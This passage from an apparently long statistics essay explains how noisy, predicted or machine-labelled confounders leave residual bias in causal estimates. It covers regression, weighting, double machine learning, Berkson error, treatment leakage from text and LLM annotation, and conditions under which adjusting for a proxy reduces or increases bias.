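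The formula for θ gives the same answer. The correlation between severity and label is 0.8, because a coin toss would already be right half the time and 90 percent accuracy covers four fifths of the distance from there to perfection. The squared correlation, which plays the part of the reliability, is 0.64. Treatment and severity have a correlation of 0.6, so

θ = (1 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64 × 0.36) = 0.47

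A label that is 90 percent accurate is therefore a much worse control than a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8. In this example, 95 percent accuracy would leave 27 percent of the confounding, and 99 percent accuracy would leave 6 percent. These figures make it easy to believe Egami and Shin's warning about labels that are more than 90 percent accurate.

### Why matching and weighting do not help

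Matching patients with the same label does no better than stratification or regression, the simplest forms of adjustment. The difference is 0.112 among patients labelled severe and 0.112 among the rest, so matching also gives 0.112 on average.

Weighting counts each patient in inverse proportion to the estimated chance of the treatment that patient received. Of the patients labelled severe, 74 percent took the drug, so each treated one counts 1/0.74 times and each untreated one 1/0.26 times. After weighting, exactly half of each treatment group has the label "severe", and the researcher's table of group characteristics looks like that of a randomised trial. But 64 percent of the weighted treated group is actually severe, compared with 36 percent of the weighted untreated group. This 28-point gap is 47 percent of the original gap between 80 and 20 percent. Multiplying 0.28 by the effect of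 severity, 0.4, gives 0.112 again.

Nab and colleagues derived exact formulas for the bias when a yes-or-no confounder is misclassified. With these numbers, their formula for weighting gives 0.112, the same as regression. The two methods agree here partly because the example is symmetric. In general they leave biases of different sizes, though always of the same sign.

Some newer methods choose the weights so that the groups' averages of the recorded covariates match exactly, even in a small sample. Wen and Yan (2024) prove in *Covariate balancing with measurement error* that the averages of the true covariates still differ between the groups, even as the sample grows. With normally distributed noise, the gap in the true covariate equals the variance of the noise times a number that describes how steeply the weights rise with the recorded value. The weights have to be steep when the groups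 differ a lot to begin with, so the gap is widest where confounding is strongest. Researchers usually check the weights by comparing group averages after weighting, but that comparison also uses W, so it doesn't reveal the gap.

In a simulation by Perrett and Kanopka, confounding remained even after adjusting for a long questionnaire. They generated data on 1,000 people for their college example, with its 100 questions about motivation. Regression on the total score overstated the effect of college by 0.05 standard deviations, and weighting on the same score overstated it by 0.13. Entering all 100 answers separately did about as well as the total score with regression and slightly better with weighting. Part of the larger bias under weighting may have arisen because they generated college attendance from one type of probability curve and fitted another.

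They also tested the methods on real people, using data from an experiment by Keller and colleagues that randomly assigned participants to training in mathematics or vocabulary after asking which they preferred. Keeping only the participants who got their preference produces a dataset in which people in effect chose their own treatment, and the full experiment provides a benchmark. In the experiment, mathematics training raised scores on a later test by 0.76 points. In the self-selected data, regression with a 12-question pretest of ability and about ten other controls gave an estimate of 1.24, and weighting gave 0.99. The interval around the weighting estimate included 0.76, so only regression clearly failed. Error in the pretest may not be the only reason it failed, because people may choose mathematics for reasons that none of the controls capture. But a model that also included the error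 in the pretest came close to the benchmark, which suggests that this error accounts for most of the failure.

### Why flexible machine learning does not help

Machine learning can fit relationships of almost any shape, and economists now often use it for adjustment through a method called double machine learning. An algorithm uses the controls to predict the treatment and, separately, the outcome. The analyst subtracts these predictions from the actual values and regresses what is left of the outcome on what is left of the treatment.

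In the linear example with normal variables, average sales on days with rating W are 0.4W, and no algorithm can predict sales from ratings better than that. The remainder, T − 0.4W, still has a covariance of 0.1 with temperature. Dividing this by the remainder's variance of 0.8 gives 0.125. A better learning method brings the analyst closer to the correct adjustment for W, but that adjustment doesn't fully account for U. Song and Hong attribute the bias to the variables adjusted for, not to the learning method.

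They tested this with gradient boosting, an algorithm that adds up many small decision trees. The simulated confounder had linear effects on treatment and outcome, three questionnaire items measured it, and the true effect of treatment was 0.30. With 1,000 observations and a reliability of 0.63, the estimate was too high by 0.086 on average, close to the 0.085 that the theory predicts. At a reliability of 0.93, the bias was 0.026, against a predicted 0.018. The small excess arose because the algorithm had not learned the relationships perfectly from 1,000 cases, and it showed some bias even when given the true confounder. More data would remove this excess but not the bias that the theory predicts.

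Flexible models do help when the confounder's effects are strongly curved. If the confounder is also measured well, fitting the curve can reduce bias more than correcting for measurement error. When Song and Hong made the confounder's effects U-shaped, with a reliability of 0.93, gradient boosting had a bias of 0.054, compared with 0.153 for a model that corrected for measurement error but assumed linear effects.

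Studies that use machine learning often have hundreds of controls, many of them noisy. Kim and Song (2024), in *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls*, show that two controls with correlated errors contribute to the bias even if one predicts only the treatment and the other only the outcome. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, they measured each of 200 controls twice with a reliability of 0.8 and used the average. Without a correction for the noise, the estimates were centred more than three standard errors from the true value.

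### Bias that levels off in a neural network

Confounding also affects deep neural networks, where the variable of interest may be a whole image. A network that predicts a disease from brain scans can use signs of a patient's age in the scan, so an effect of age can be mistaken for an effect of the brain. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by refitting the network's last layer as a regression that includes the confounder as a control.

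One test of the method used simulated images with three patches of varying brightness. The confounder made two of the patches brighter and also raised the outcome directly. One of these two patches had no effect of its own on the outcome, but a network could use it to predict the confounder. When the analysis controlled for the exact confounder, the bias in the image's estimated effect shrank towards zero as the training data grew.

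They then gave the network a corrupted control instead, a mixture of the true confounder and random noise. The share of noise ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, where an equal mixture corresponds to a reliability of 0.5. They trained on samples of 400 to 25,600 images and repeated each setting 50 times. With any noise in the control, the bias eventually stopped falling as they added images. It levelled off at a higher value when there was more noise, and with pure noise it levelled off at the same value as in a network with no control. The variance of the estimates hardly depended on the noise, so an analyst who looked only at the spread of repeated estimates would not have detected the bias.

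The images were small and the confounder had a simple additive effect, so the height of the plateaus does not generalize to brain scans, but in theory they should be flat for any learner. Pfeuffer and colleagues note that a noisy control may be the output of an earlier estimation step. But the noise in their experiment was independent of the true confounder, whereas a trained model's errors often depend on it.

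## Is a model's prediction the same as a noisy measurement?

A trained model usually makes a different kind of error from people rating the heat. The ratings scatter around the true temperature, so on days that are 2 units hotter than average, the mean rating is 2. A good prediction is instead right on average for each predicted value, so on days when the model predicts 2, the mean temperature is 2. No variable that contains error can have both properties. A model may also use the treatment or the outcome to predict the confounder, which can remove the remaining confounding or overcorrect for it.

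### Classical and Berkson error

Classical noise is unrelated to the true value, so the recorded values vary more than the true values do. Berkson error, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1950, is unrelated to the recorded value, so the recorded values vary less than the true values do.

Predictions from a regression have Berkson error by construction, as *Berkson Error* (2026) points out. If the errors rose or fell with the predictions, the least-squares fit could have made the errors smaller by scaling the predictions up or down. In the ice cream example, the best linear prediction of temperature from the ratings is 0.8W, since the slope of U on W is 1/1.25. The predictions have a variance of 0.8, and the errors, U − 0.8W, have a variance of 0.2 and are uncorrelated with W.

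People can also make errors of this kind. Hyslop and Imbens (2000), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, consider survey respondents who know they are unsure of a number and so give their best estimate. The error in such an answer is uncorrelated with the answer and therefore correlated with the truth. Hyslop and Imbens show that an optimal prediction causes no bias as a regressor but biases the slope towards zero as an outcome, which is the reverse of the usual rule about noise. In the ice cream example, regressing deaths on 0.8W alone gives the correct slope of 1, while regressing 0.8W on ice cream sales gives 0.4 instead of 0.5.

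An analyst who compares the predicted confounders of treated and untreated groups will therefore find the groups more alike than they are. Hyslop and Imbens also stress that the bias depends on the information used to make the prediction and can go in either direction. When the prediction serves as a control, it matters most whether that information included the treatment.

### Four predictions of the same temperature

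Let P stand for whatever variable takes the place of temperature. Ice cream has no effect in the example, so we can write

Y = U + ε = P + (U − P) + ε

A regression of deaths on sales and P leaves the prediction error, U − P, in the noise. It gives the correct coefficients, 0 for sales and 1 for P, if the combined noise (U − P) + ε is uncorrelated with both sales and P.

When we use the raw ratings, P equals W, and the prediction error is the raters' noise with its sign reversed. This noise is related to W but not to sales, and the false effect is 0.125, as derived earlier.

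Replacing W with the calibrated prediction 0.8W removes the correlation between the error and P, but the error is now correlated with sales:

Cov(U − 0.8W, T) = 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1

Days with high sales tend to be hotter than their ratings indicate. The false effect stays at 0.125 because rescaling a control changes only the control's own coefficient, here from 0.75 to 0.94. Berkson error in a confounder does not bias the treatment's coefficient only when the error is unrelated to both the treatment and the prediction.

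A model that receives both the ratings and the sales can meet that condition. It looks for weights a and b that make the error U − aT − bW uncorrelated with both inputs, which requires

1.0 a + 0.5 b = 0.5

0.5 a + 1.25 b = 1.0

The solution is a = 0.125 and b = 0.75, so the prediction is 0.125T + 0.75W. Its error is uncorrelated with sales and ratings, and therefore with the prediction. Regressing deaths on sales and this prediction gives coefficients of 0 for sales and 1 for the prediction, so no confounding remains.

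Finally, suppose the model also uses the number of deaths, and the outcome noise ε has variance 1. Deaths are then a second, noisier reading of temperature. The prediction from sales and ratings has an error variance of 0.1875, so the best combination gives deaths a weight of 0.1875/(0.1875 + 1) = 0.158 and the earlier prediction a weight of 0.842:

P = 0.842 × (0.125T + 0.75W) + 0.158Y = 0.105T + 0.632W + 0.158Y

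This is the most accurate prediction of temperature so far, but it contains some of the outcome's noise, ε, so P is now correlated with ε. Once we remove what sales predict, P has a covariance of 0.75 with deaths and a variance of 0.592. Its coefficient is 0.75/0.592 = 1.27, which is too large. The slope of P on sales is 0.5, so Cochran's formula gives ice cream a coefficient of 0.5 − 1.27 × 0.5 = −0.13, and ice cream now appears to prevent deaths.

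| Prediction of temperature | Squared correlation with temperature | Coefficient of the prediction | False effect of ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings: W | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Calibrated ratings: 0.8W | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.125 |
| From sales and ratings: 0.125T + 0.75W | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0 |
| From sales, ratings and deaths: 0.105T + 0.632W + 0.158Y | 0.84 | 1.27 | −0.13 |

The overshoot grows with the noise in the outcome. It would be −0.08 if ε had a variance of 0.25, and −0.16 if ε had a variance of 4. A prediction from ratings and deaths without sales gives an estimate of exactly zero here only because ice cream has no effect. If each unit of sales added 0.5 deaths, that prediction would lead to an estimate of 0.39. Somebody who tested the procedure only on simulated data with no true effect would miss the problem.

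### Where the right weights come from

The prediction from sales and ratings contains no information that the regression of deaths on sales and ratings lacked. The two regressions have the same fitted values. The prediction adds the pair of weights, which the analyst can learn only from training cases where U was measured.

Suppose each unit of ice cream really added 0.3 deaths. Regressing deaths on sales and ratings would then give coefficients of 0.425 for sales and 0.75 for ratings. The data on sales, ratings and deaths can't show how much of the 0.425 is the effect of ice cream and how much arises because high sales are a sign of heat. Thermometer readings for a set of days would show that sales have a weight of 0.125 when sales and ratings are used together to predict heat. Subtracting this from 0.425 leaves 0.3 as the effect of ice cream.

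Epidemiologists call this method regression calibration. As *An augmented likelihood approach for the Cox proportional hazards model* describes it, the analyst predicts the true variable from the error-prone one and the error-free covariates, then uses the prediction in the outcome model. *Use of Two-Part Regression Calibration Model to Correct for Measurement Error* states the rule that every confounder in the outcome model must also be in the calibration model, which makes the prediction. In its application to vegetable intake and mortality, that meant eight variables, including smoking, education and body mass index. It also warns that so many inputs can cause overfitting, and that some may not help predict intake. In that application, the exposure is noisy and the confounders are exact. When the confounder is the noisy variable, the treatment must be an input to the calibration model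 by the same rule.

The training cases must also resemble the study. If the thermometer readings came from days when the shops set their sales at random, sales would not help the model predict heat. The model would learn to predict heat as 0.8W, and the false effect of 0.125 would return. An off-the-shelf model trained for another purpose, without access to the treatment, has much the same problem.

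D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler (2023), in *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model*, show that the usual advice to include the outcome when filling in a missing covariate applies to random draws and not to best guesses. In their example, the true slope is 2 and 37.5 percent of the covariate's values are missing. Filling the gaps with fixed predictions gives a slope of 2 if the prediction leaves out the outcome, and about 2.1 if it includes it. Filling them with random draws from the range of plausible values gives 1.4 without the outcome and 2 with it.

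The same happens in the ice cream example. If we add random noise to the prediction from sales and ratings, so that it varies as much as real temperatures do, the false effect goes back to 0.125, but if we do this to the prediction that also used deaths, the false effect is zero. So an analyst needs to know whether a model returns its best guess or a random plausible value. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues report that the developers of QRISK, a widely used British score of heart disease risk, first filled in missing cholesterol values with random draws that ignored the outcome. Cholesterol, a known risk factor, had a coefficient of zero until they corrected the mistake.

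### Why predictions avoid the extremes

Predictions of a quantity tend to be too low where the truth is high and too high where it is low. On days that are 2 units hotter than average, the ratings W average 2, so the calibrated prediction 0.8W averages only 1.6. This is the same attenuation that occurs with a noisy regressor, but it happens during training, when the model regresses the true confounder on imperfect inputs.

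*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2024) shows that predictions shrink toward the mean even when the training data are evenly spread and the labels are perfect, and that a larger training sample doesn't remove the shrinkage. Researchers often blame it on poor training or a shortage of extreme examples, but Ting attributes it to noise in the inputs. Ting's application is estimating the properties of stars from their spectra. If the noise in an input is a tenth as large as the spread of the true signal, the predictions shrink by 1 percent, and if it is as large as the spread, they shrink by half. Inputs that contain no noise but are only loosely related to the target have the same effect, because the variance of a calibrated prediction equals the part of the target's variance that the inputs explain.

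Jakob and Heinrich (2026) measured this compression in *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning*. Their predictions, based on 25 million geolocated tweets, explained 70 percent of the variation in average years of schooling among Mexican municipalities and 65 percent among US counties. The prediction error had a correlation of about −0.6 with true schooling. A calibrated prediction should have a correlation of −√(1 − R²), which is −0.55 for Mexico and −0.59 for the United States, so the compression is about what we should expect from a model that works properly.

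Jakob and Heinrich then compared regressions using predicted schooling with regressions using the true figures. In Mexico, the slope of schooling on wealth was 0.74 with true schooling and 0.55 with predicted schooling, which fits Hyslop and Imbens's result for an outcome. The slope of wealth on schooling was 0.74 with true schooling and 0.79 with predicted schooling. They attribute this excess mainly to compression, but that seems inconsistent with their own numbers. Dividing 0.55 by 0.79 gives the predictions 69 percent of the variance of true schooling, almost exactly what a calibrated prediction with an R² of 0.70 should have. With a calibrated prediction, compression and noise cancel, so the slope should have been right.

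A better explanation for the excess is "correlated learning". How much people tweet depends on their wealth as well as their schooling, and the tweets predicted a municipality's wealth better than schooling did (an R² of 0.64, compared with 0.57). The predicted schooling therefore partly reflected wealth, which was the outcome. In the same way, a predicted confounder can absorb information about the outcome even when the outcome isn't an input. The adjusted estimate can then overshoot, as it did when the model used deaths to predict temperature.

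Jakob and Heinrich removed the compression by penalising the model for errors at the extremes. The slope with schooling as the outcome then became 0.75, close to the true value, but the slope with schooling as the regressor fell to 0.58 and R² dropped by about 10 percentage points. Simply stretching the predictions of a confounder does not reduce the confounding, because adjusting for 0.8W leaves the same false effect as adjusting for W.

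### Labels whose errors differ between groups

So far, the errors have been unrelated to the treatment given the true confounder, except where the model itself used the treatment. When a model labels text, its errors are often related to the treatment even given the true confounder. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) warned early, in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, that researchers cannot treat a classifier's output as the truth in a causal analysis. One of their examples is a classifier that infers from hospital discharge notes whether patients smoke. Smoking is the treatment there, but the same problem arises with a confounder. They allowed the classifier's error rate to depend on every other variable in the analysis, and estimated it separately for each combination of confounder and outcome.

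Keith and colleagues note that language-processing systems are less accurate for languages with little training data and perform unequally across racial and gender groups. They add that nobody knows how these disparities affect causal estimates. If one of these groups receives the treatment more often, the errors in the predicted label will be correlated with the treatment.

Language models respond to features of a text that are unrelated to the concept they are supposed to score. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that cues of prestige shifted scores by 12 to 13 points and changes of context by 69 to 85 points. It concludes that errors this large and systematic can weaken, exaggerate or even reverse a relationship. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether backing from a famous investor helps start-ups grow, and controls for the quality of each business plan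 using a language model's scores. If the plans mention the investor, the backed firms' scores will be too high, and the researcher will subtract too much when adjusting for quality.

Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026) report less alarming evidence in *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* They had a language model estimate characteristics of Chinese workers' jobs, such as weekly hours and computer use, from other survey answers. They then related both the estimates and the workers' own answers to job satisfaction. In 48 comparisons, the model's estimates never had a statistically significant coefficient with the opposite sign to that of the workers' answers. Most of the estimates' coefficients were smaller, though, and a control variable with a weakened coefficient leaves confounding behind.

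In the earlier hospital example, the classifier mislabelled 10 percent of every group, or 1,000 of the 10,000 patients. The table shows how much the pattern of errors matters by changing only which patients are mislabelled. The patients, the useless drug and the return rates stay the same. "Mild" means not severely ill.

| Labelling errors | Accuracy | False effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of every group | 90% | 0.112 |
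| 500 treated severe patients labelled mild, 500 untreated mild patients labelled severe | 90% | 0.133 |
| 250 treated severe patients labelled mild, 250 untreated mild patients labelled severe | 95% | 0.080 |
| 500 treated mild patients labelled severe, 500 untreated severe patients labelled mild | 90% | −0.044 |
| About 44 percent of treated mild and untreated severe patients, 1.6 percent of the others | 90% | 0 |

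A classifier produces the negative result if it gives too much weight to the drug as a sign of severity. Among the patients it labels severe, all 500 untreated patients are severe, but 500 of the 4,500 treated patients are not, so the drug appears to protect people. In the last row, the classifier gives the drug the right weight. Within each label, the treated and untreated groups then contain the same share of severe patients, so the confounding disappears even though one label in ten is wrong.

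### When the text reveals the treatment

Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022) named a related problem, treatment leakage, in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*. It occurs when the text depends on the treatment even among cases with the same true confounder. For example, a doctor's note may describe how ill a patient is and also mention the drug the patient went on to receive. If a model estimates severity from the whole note, its estimate can then depend on the drug as well.

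We can add leakage to the ice cream example. Suppose the raters see long queues at the ice cream stands and raise their ratings, so that

W = U + κT + noise

where κ is the strength of the leak. The part of W that sales do not predict is the same as before, so the coefficient of the ratings is still 0.75. But the slope of W on T rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + κ, and Cochran's formula gives

coefficient of T = 0.5 − 0.75 × (0.5 + κ) = 0.125 − 0.75κ

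A leak of κ = 1/6 removes the false effect, because the ratings then combine sales and temperature in the same proportion as the ideal prediction, 0.125T + 0.75W. A leak of 0.5 gives an estimated effect of −0.25, and a leak of 0.83 gives −0.5, which is as far from the truth as the crude estimate. Information about the treatment can therefore help or harm, depending on how much the ratings contain. Training on cases with a known U sets the right amount, but nothing ensures that a text leaks that amount.

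Daoud and colleagues studied the effect in documents generated by the language model GPT-2, in which some paragraphs reflected an unobserved confounder and others the treatment. The true effect was 5. Regression gave 5.5 with the true confounder and −2.3 without it. Weighting on the full texts gave −7.0, which was worse than ignoring them. The full texts predicted treatment almost perfectly, so hardly any treated unit had a comparable untreated one. Deleting the paragraphs about the treatment changed the estimate to 3.5, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.8. Deleting some paragraphs about the confounder as well lowered it to −2.9.

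This was a single simulation with an extreme leak, and the researchers knew which paragraphs to delete because they had generated them. In a real document, the treatment may affect the tone throughout, in which case deleting particular paragraphs would not remove its influence. In 2020, Keith and colleagues called it an open problem whether text can be used to adjust only for confounders.

One precaution is to use only text written before the treatment, so that the treatment can't affect the text. Keith and colleagues describe a study of psychiatric medication that applied classifiers for depression and anxiety to people's tweets from before they took the drugs. But Daoud and colleagues point out that a policy document may announce a measure years before it takes effect. Earlier text can therefore reveal the treatment too, which mainly makes the estimate less precise.

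Information can also leak through the prompt. Jiang and colleagues had to correct the first version of their paper because they had asked the model for several job characteristics in one request. Answers they had removed from the material for one characteristic, such as those about management duties, were still visible in the material for another. This may have inflated the agreement between the model and the survey. For the new version, they scored each characteristic in a separate request. Anyone who predicts a confounder from a full patient record or survey profile could similarly leave the treatment or the outcome visible to the model.

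### Why accuracy does not show how much confounding is left

A more accurate prediction of a confounder does not always leave less bias. In the hospital table, four classifiers with 90 percent accuracy leave false effects ranging from −0.044 to 0.133, and two of these effects are closer to the true value of zero than the one left by the classifier with 95 percent accuracy. The same happens with temperature, a continuous confounder. The most accurate prediction, with a squared correlation of 0.84, leaves a larger bias than the raw ratings, with 0.80, and the prediction that leaves no bias has a squared correlation between these two.

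Accuracy also depends on how common the confounder is. If only 10 percent of patients are severely ill, a classifier that labels nobody as severe is right 90 percent of the time, but adjusting for its label removes no confounding. Even when errors are unrelated to everything else, the share of confounding that remains, θ, depends on how closely the treatment follows the confounder, which no accuracy score measures.

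Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, used simulated labels for an outcome to show that a more accurate annotator can give a worse estimate. The true effect of a drug on side effects, as a logistic regression coefficient, was 1.0. Labels from an annotator that was right 85 percent of the time, with random mistakes, gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were right about 94 percent of the time, but one missed side effects mainly in treated patients and the other mainly in untreated ones. Their labels gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, respectively, both further from the true value.

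Yang and Wang had eight language models regrade pupils' essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. The programme's effect was 0.44 with the human grades and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' grades. The model whose grades agreed best with the human ones did not give the effect closest to 0.44. In a second study, on Russian state television, some models' labels reproduced the original finding about how the news credits and blames officials, and others reversed it. Yang and Wang studied labels for outcomes, so their figures don't carry over to confounders. But a researcher could reasonably have chosen these models for their benchmark scores, and high-scoring models with similar accuracy still disagreed on 16 to 38 percent of benchmark questions.

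A model's agreement with people on one task is weak evidence about its errors on another. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) make this argument about studies that replace human participants with language models in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They write that checking a model's agreement with people cannot rule out systematic errors, even under optimistic conditions.

To judge a predicted confounder, a reader needs its error rates for each combination of treatment and outcome. In the hospital example, that means eight error rates instead of one accuracy figure, and calculating them requires cases from the study itself whose true severity is known.

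## Can adjusting for a noisy confounder be worse than not adjusting?

Few researchers know the true confounder for any of the cases in their own study, so they can usually only choose between adjusting for a proxy and leaving it out. Leaving it out can be better when the proxy's errors depend on the treatment. In Daoud and colleagues' simulation, for example, weighting on the full texts gave a worse estimate than ignoring them. With nondifferential error, adjusting usually helps, but there are exceptions.

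### Why even a poor proxy usually helps

*Relative Asymptotic Bias from Errors of Omission and Measurement* (McCallum, 1972) and *A Note on the Use of Proxy Variables* (Wickens, 1972) considered a linear model in which one variable is missing and its proxy contains classical error. They showed that in large samples the bias is never greater with the proxy than without it.

This follows from the earlier result that the adjusted estimate lies between the crude estimate and the true effect. It equals the crude estimate only if the proxy is pure noise. The regression gives a noisier proxy less weight, which leaves confounding behind but also limits the harm a bad proxy can do. In the linear example, ratings with a reliability of only 0.1 would reduce the false effect of ice cream from 0.50 to 0.46, a slight improvement. Bollinger and Minier (2015) show in *On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates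 to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables* that adding more proxies for the same confounder shrinks the bias further without changing its sign.

### Yes-or-no confounders

In 1980 the epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued that the same ordering holds for a yes-or-no confounder with nondifferential errors. According to Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, researchers then cited this rule without qualification for three decades, although nobody had proved it. They proved it for cases where the confounder changes the outcome in the same direction among treated and untreated people, and gave a counterexample showing that it can fail without this condition.

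In the counterexample, having the confounder raises the risk of the outcome from 2 to 12 percent among treated people but lowers it from 9 to 0.5 percent among untreated people. The label marks everyone who has the confounder, but it also marks a quarter of those who don't. The table shows the resulting average risks, calculated from the counterexample's data.

| | Crude | Adjusted for the label | True |
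|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if treated | 7.96% | 7.00% | 6.48% |
| Risk if untreated | 6.40% | 5.82% | 5.20% |
| Ratio of the risks | 1.244 | 1.203 | 1.246 |
| Difference in percentage points | 1.56 | 1.18 | 1.28 |

Adjustment brings each of the two risks closer to its true value, but it removes about two thirds of the error in the treated group's risk and only about half in the untreated group's. Both unadjusted risks were too high, and their errors nearly cancelled in the ratio, so removing them unevenly makes the ratio worse. The difference between the risks improves, although it overshoots the true value. A less accurate label can do better here. If the label also missed some people who have the confounder, the adjusted odds ratio would at first move towards the true value as the share missed increased, and would equal it when the label missed 32 percent of them.

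Ogburn and VanderWeele expect such reversals to be rare, but they give some possible medical examples. Sickle cell trait and α⁺-thalassaemia are inherited blood conditions that each protect against malaria, yet people who have both seem to lose the protection. In a study of one condition's effect on malaria, the other would be a confounder whose effect changes direction depending on whether a person has the first.

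The rule holds even with a reversal if the researcher wants only the effect on the people who took the treatment. The data already contain their outcomes with treatment, so the researcher only has to estimate what their outcomes would have been without it. That leaves one error for adjustment to reduce, and no second error that was offsetting it.

Researchers can also check the data for a reversal. Ogburn and VanderWeele thought this check could detect a reversal but not rule one out. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, shows that it can also rule one out. In the hospital example, treated patients under each label include both severe and mild cases, but the proportion of severe cases is higher among those labelled severe. The share returning to hospital is 0.589 for those labelled severe and 0.323 for those labelled not severe, so severity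 must raise the risk among treated patients. The corresponding shares for untreated patients, 0.477 and 0.211, show the same. This reasoning requires a confounder that really has only two values and a label whose errors are nondifferential.

### Confounders with more than two values

Simulations by Fung and Howe seemed to extend Greenland's rule to confounders with several categories. Hermann Brenner then showed in 1993 that adjusting for a misclassified confounder of this kind can increase the bias or reverse its direction.

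Suppose another hospital has 1,000 mild, 1,000 moderate and 1,000 severe patients. Doctors give a useless drug to 10 percent of the mild patients and 90 percent of the others. All the severe patients later return to hospital, and none of the others do. There are 900 severe patients among the 1,900 treated and 100 among the 1,100 untreated, so the crude difference in return rates is 0.47 − 0.09 = 0.38.

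Suppose the database records only whether a case was moderate. Among moderate patients nobody returns, so the difference is zero. Among the remaining patients, who are either mild or severe cases, 90 percent of the treated and 10 percent of the untreated return, a difference of 0.8. Averaging the two differences over all patients gives 0.53, which is further from the true value of zero than the crude 0.38. The records are accurate, but they group together the two kinds of patients who differ most.

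Ogburn and VanderWeele extended their result in 2013 to confounders with several ordered levels. Zhang and Lee (2025), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, give a more general theorem for treatments that people either receive or don't. The crude, adjusted and true effects fall in that order, with the adjusted one in the middle, under three conditions:

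- The confounder moves the treatment in one direction throughout its range, and likewise the outcome.
- The error in the proxy is nondifferential.
- The proxy rises with the confounder in a strong sense, so that a higher recorded value makes higher true values more likely across the whole range and not just on average.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose sicker patients are more likely both to get a drug and to return to hospital. Among patients with the same recorded severity, the treated ones are still sicker on average, so the adjusted estimate makes the drug look worse than it is. The crude estimate has this bias too, but it also mixes patients with different recorded severity. Those with higher recorded severity are treated more often and return more often, which makes the drug look even worse. The third condition fails in the database that records only moderate cases. There,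 doctors more often treat the group that never returns, so mixing the groups offsets some of the bias.

The theorem covers many ordinary kinds of error. It applies to additive noise with a normal distribution, or any other distribution with a single peak and thin enough tails. It also applies to binning, as when a survey records age or income only as a range, and to yes-or-no labels that do better than chance. Zhang and Lee mention that some errors are deliberate, such as the noise added to the 2020 US census to protect privacy.

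An analyst can partly check these conditions. If the confounder raises both treatment and outcome, the share of people treated and the average outcome within each treatment group should both rise with the recorded value. If either doesn't, at least one condition is false, though passing the check doesn't prove that they all hold.

### Small samples

McCallum and Wickens compared only bias. Adding a proxy may increase the error in an estimate that comes from chance, because the regression estimates the treatment's effect from the variation in treatment that the proxy doesn't predict. A proxy related to the treatment leaves less of that variation.

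In *MSE dominance of least squares with errors-of-observation*, Aigner (1974) therefore compared the estimates' mean squared error, which is squared bias plus variance. By this measure, including the proxy was no longer always better, but Aigner still recommended it in a broad range of practical situations.

We can see the trade-off in the linear example if temperature's effect on deaths is 0.1 instead of 1. The crude bias is then 0.05 and the adjusted bias is 0.0125. With an outcome noise variance of 1 and n days of data, the variance of the estimate is about 1.01/n without the ratings and 1.25/n with them. The crude estimate has the smaller mean squared error up to about 100 days, and the adjusted one does after that. If the effect is 1, as before, adjusting for the ratings lowers the variance as well as the bias, because the ratings explain much of the variation in deaths.

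Carson (1983), in *On the Use of Ordinal and Dummy Explanatory Variables*, simulated samples of 100 observations in which the proxy divided the missing variable into a few ranked categories. When the treatment and the missing variable had a correlation of 0.73, the mean squared error of the treatment's coefficient was 1.61 without a proxy and 0.19 with four categories, close to the 0.15 with the exact variable. When the correlation was only 0.09, the error was about 0.16 without a proxy and between 0.14 and 0.17 with two to six categories. Carson remarks that surveys usually have so many respondents that using an available proxy is always worthwhile. Variance is therefore a weak reason to leave a proxy out of a large study.

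### When another confounder is missing

More data doesn't help if removing part of one bias uncovers another. Carson cites Barnow (1976) and Frost's *Proxy variables and specification bias* (1979) for the warning that choosing a method is harder when more than one variable contains error. A missing variable is the extreme case, since leaving it out is no worse than adjusting for a measurement of it that is pure noise.

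Suppose people also buy more ice cream at weekends, when more lifeguards are on duty, and the data don't show the day of the week. Let this additional confounder have variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 with sales, no correlation with temperature and an effect of −0.8 on deaths. It contributes a bias of −0.4, which offsets most of the 0.5 from temperature and leaves a crude estimate of 0.1. Adjusting for the heat ratings changes the estimate to −0.375, and adjusting for the exact temperature changes it to −0.53. The true effect is still zero, so adjusting increases the error, and does so more when temperature is measured exactly.

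The last figure is larger than −0.4 because adjustment also amplifies the bias from the weekend. Temperature accounts for a quarter of the variance in sales, and once that quarter is removed, the weekend accounts for a larger share of what remains. Dalal and colleagues' warning about proxies that predict the treatment well also applies here.

Offsetting biases are less of a concern when all the missing variables bias the estimate in the same direction. In studies of air pollution and crop yields, for instance, pollutants tend to occur together and none of them should help crops, so leaving one out usually makes another look more harmful than it is. *Biases in estimates of air pollution impacts* concludes that including error-prone measurements of the other pollutants reduces bias more often than not, but it finds exceptions even under strong assumptions about the error.

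A proxy may also be related to the treatment for reasons other than the confounder. Economists who study how schooling affects earnings often use family background as a proxy for ability, but some families keep their children in school longer regardless of the children's ability. The error in the proxy is then related to the treatment, which violates McCallum and Wickens's assumptions. Mellander (1997), in *On Omitted Variable Bias and Measurement Error in Returns to Schooling Estimates*, calculates how this can affect the bias. Suppose schooling has a correlation of 0.6 with ability and 0.5 with family background, while ability and family background have a correlation of only 0.2. Adjusting for family background then increases the bias from omitting ability by 11 percent. With other plausible-looking correlations, the bias changes sign.

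### Error in the treatment

Schooling data also contain errors because people misreport how long they studied. These errors make adjustment risky even when the confounder is measured exactly.

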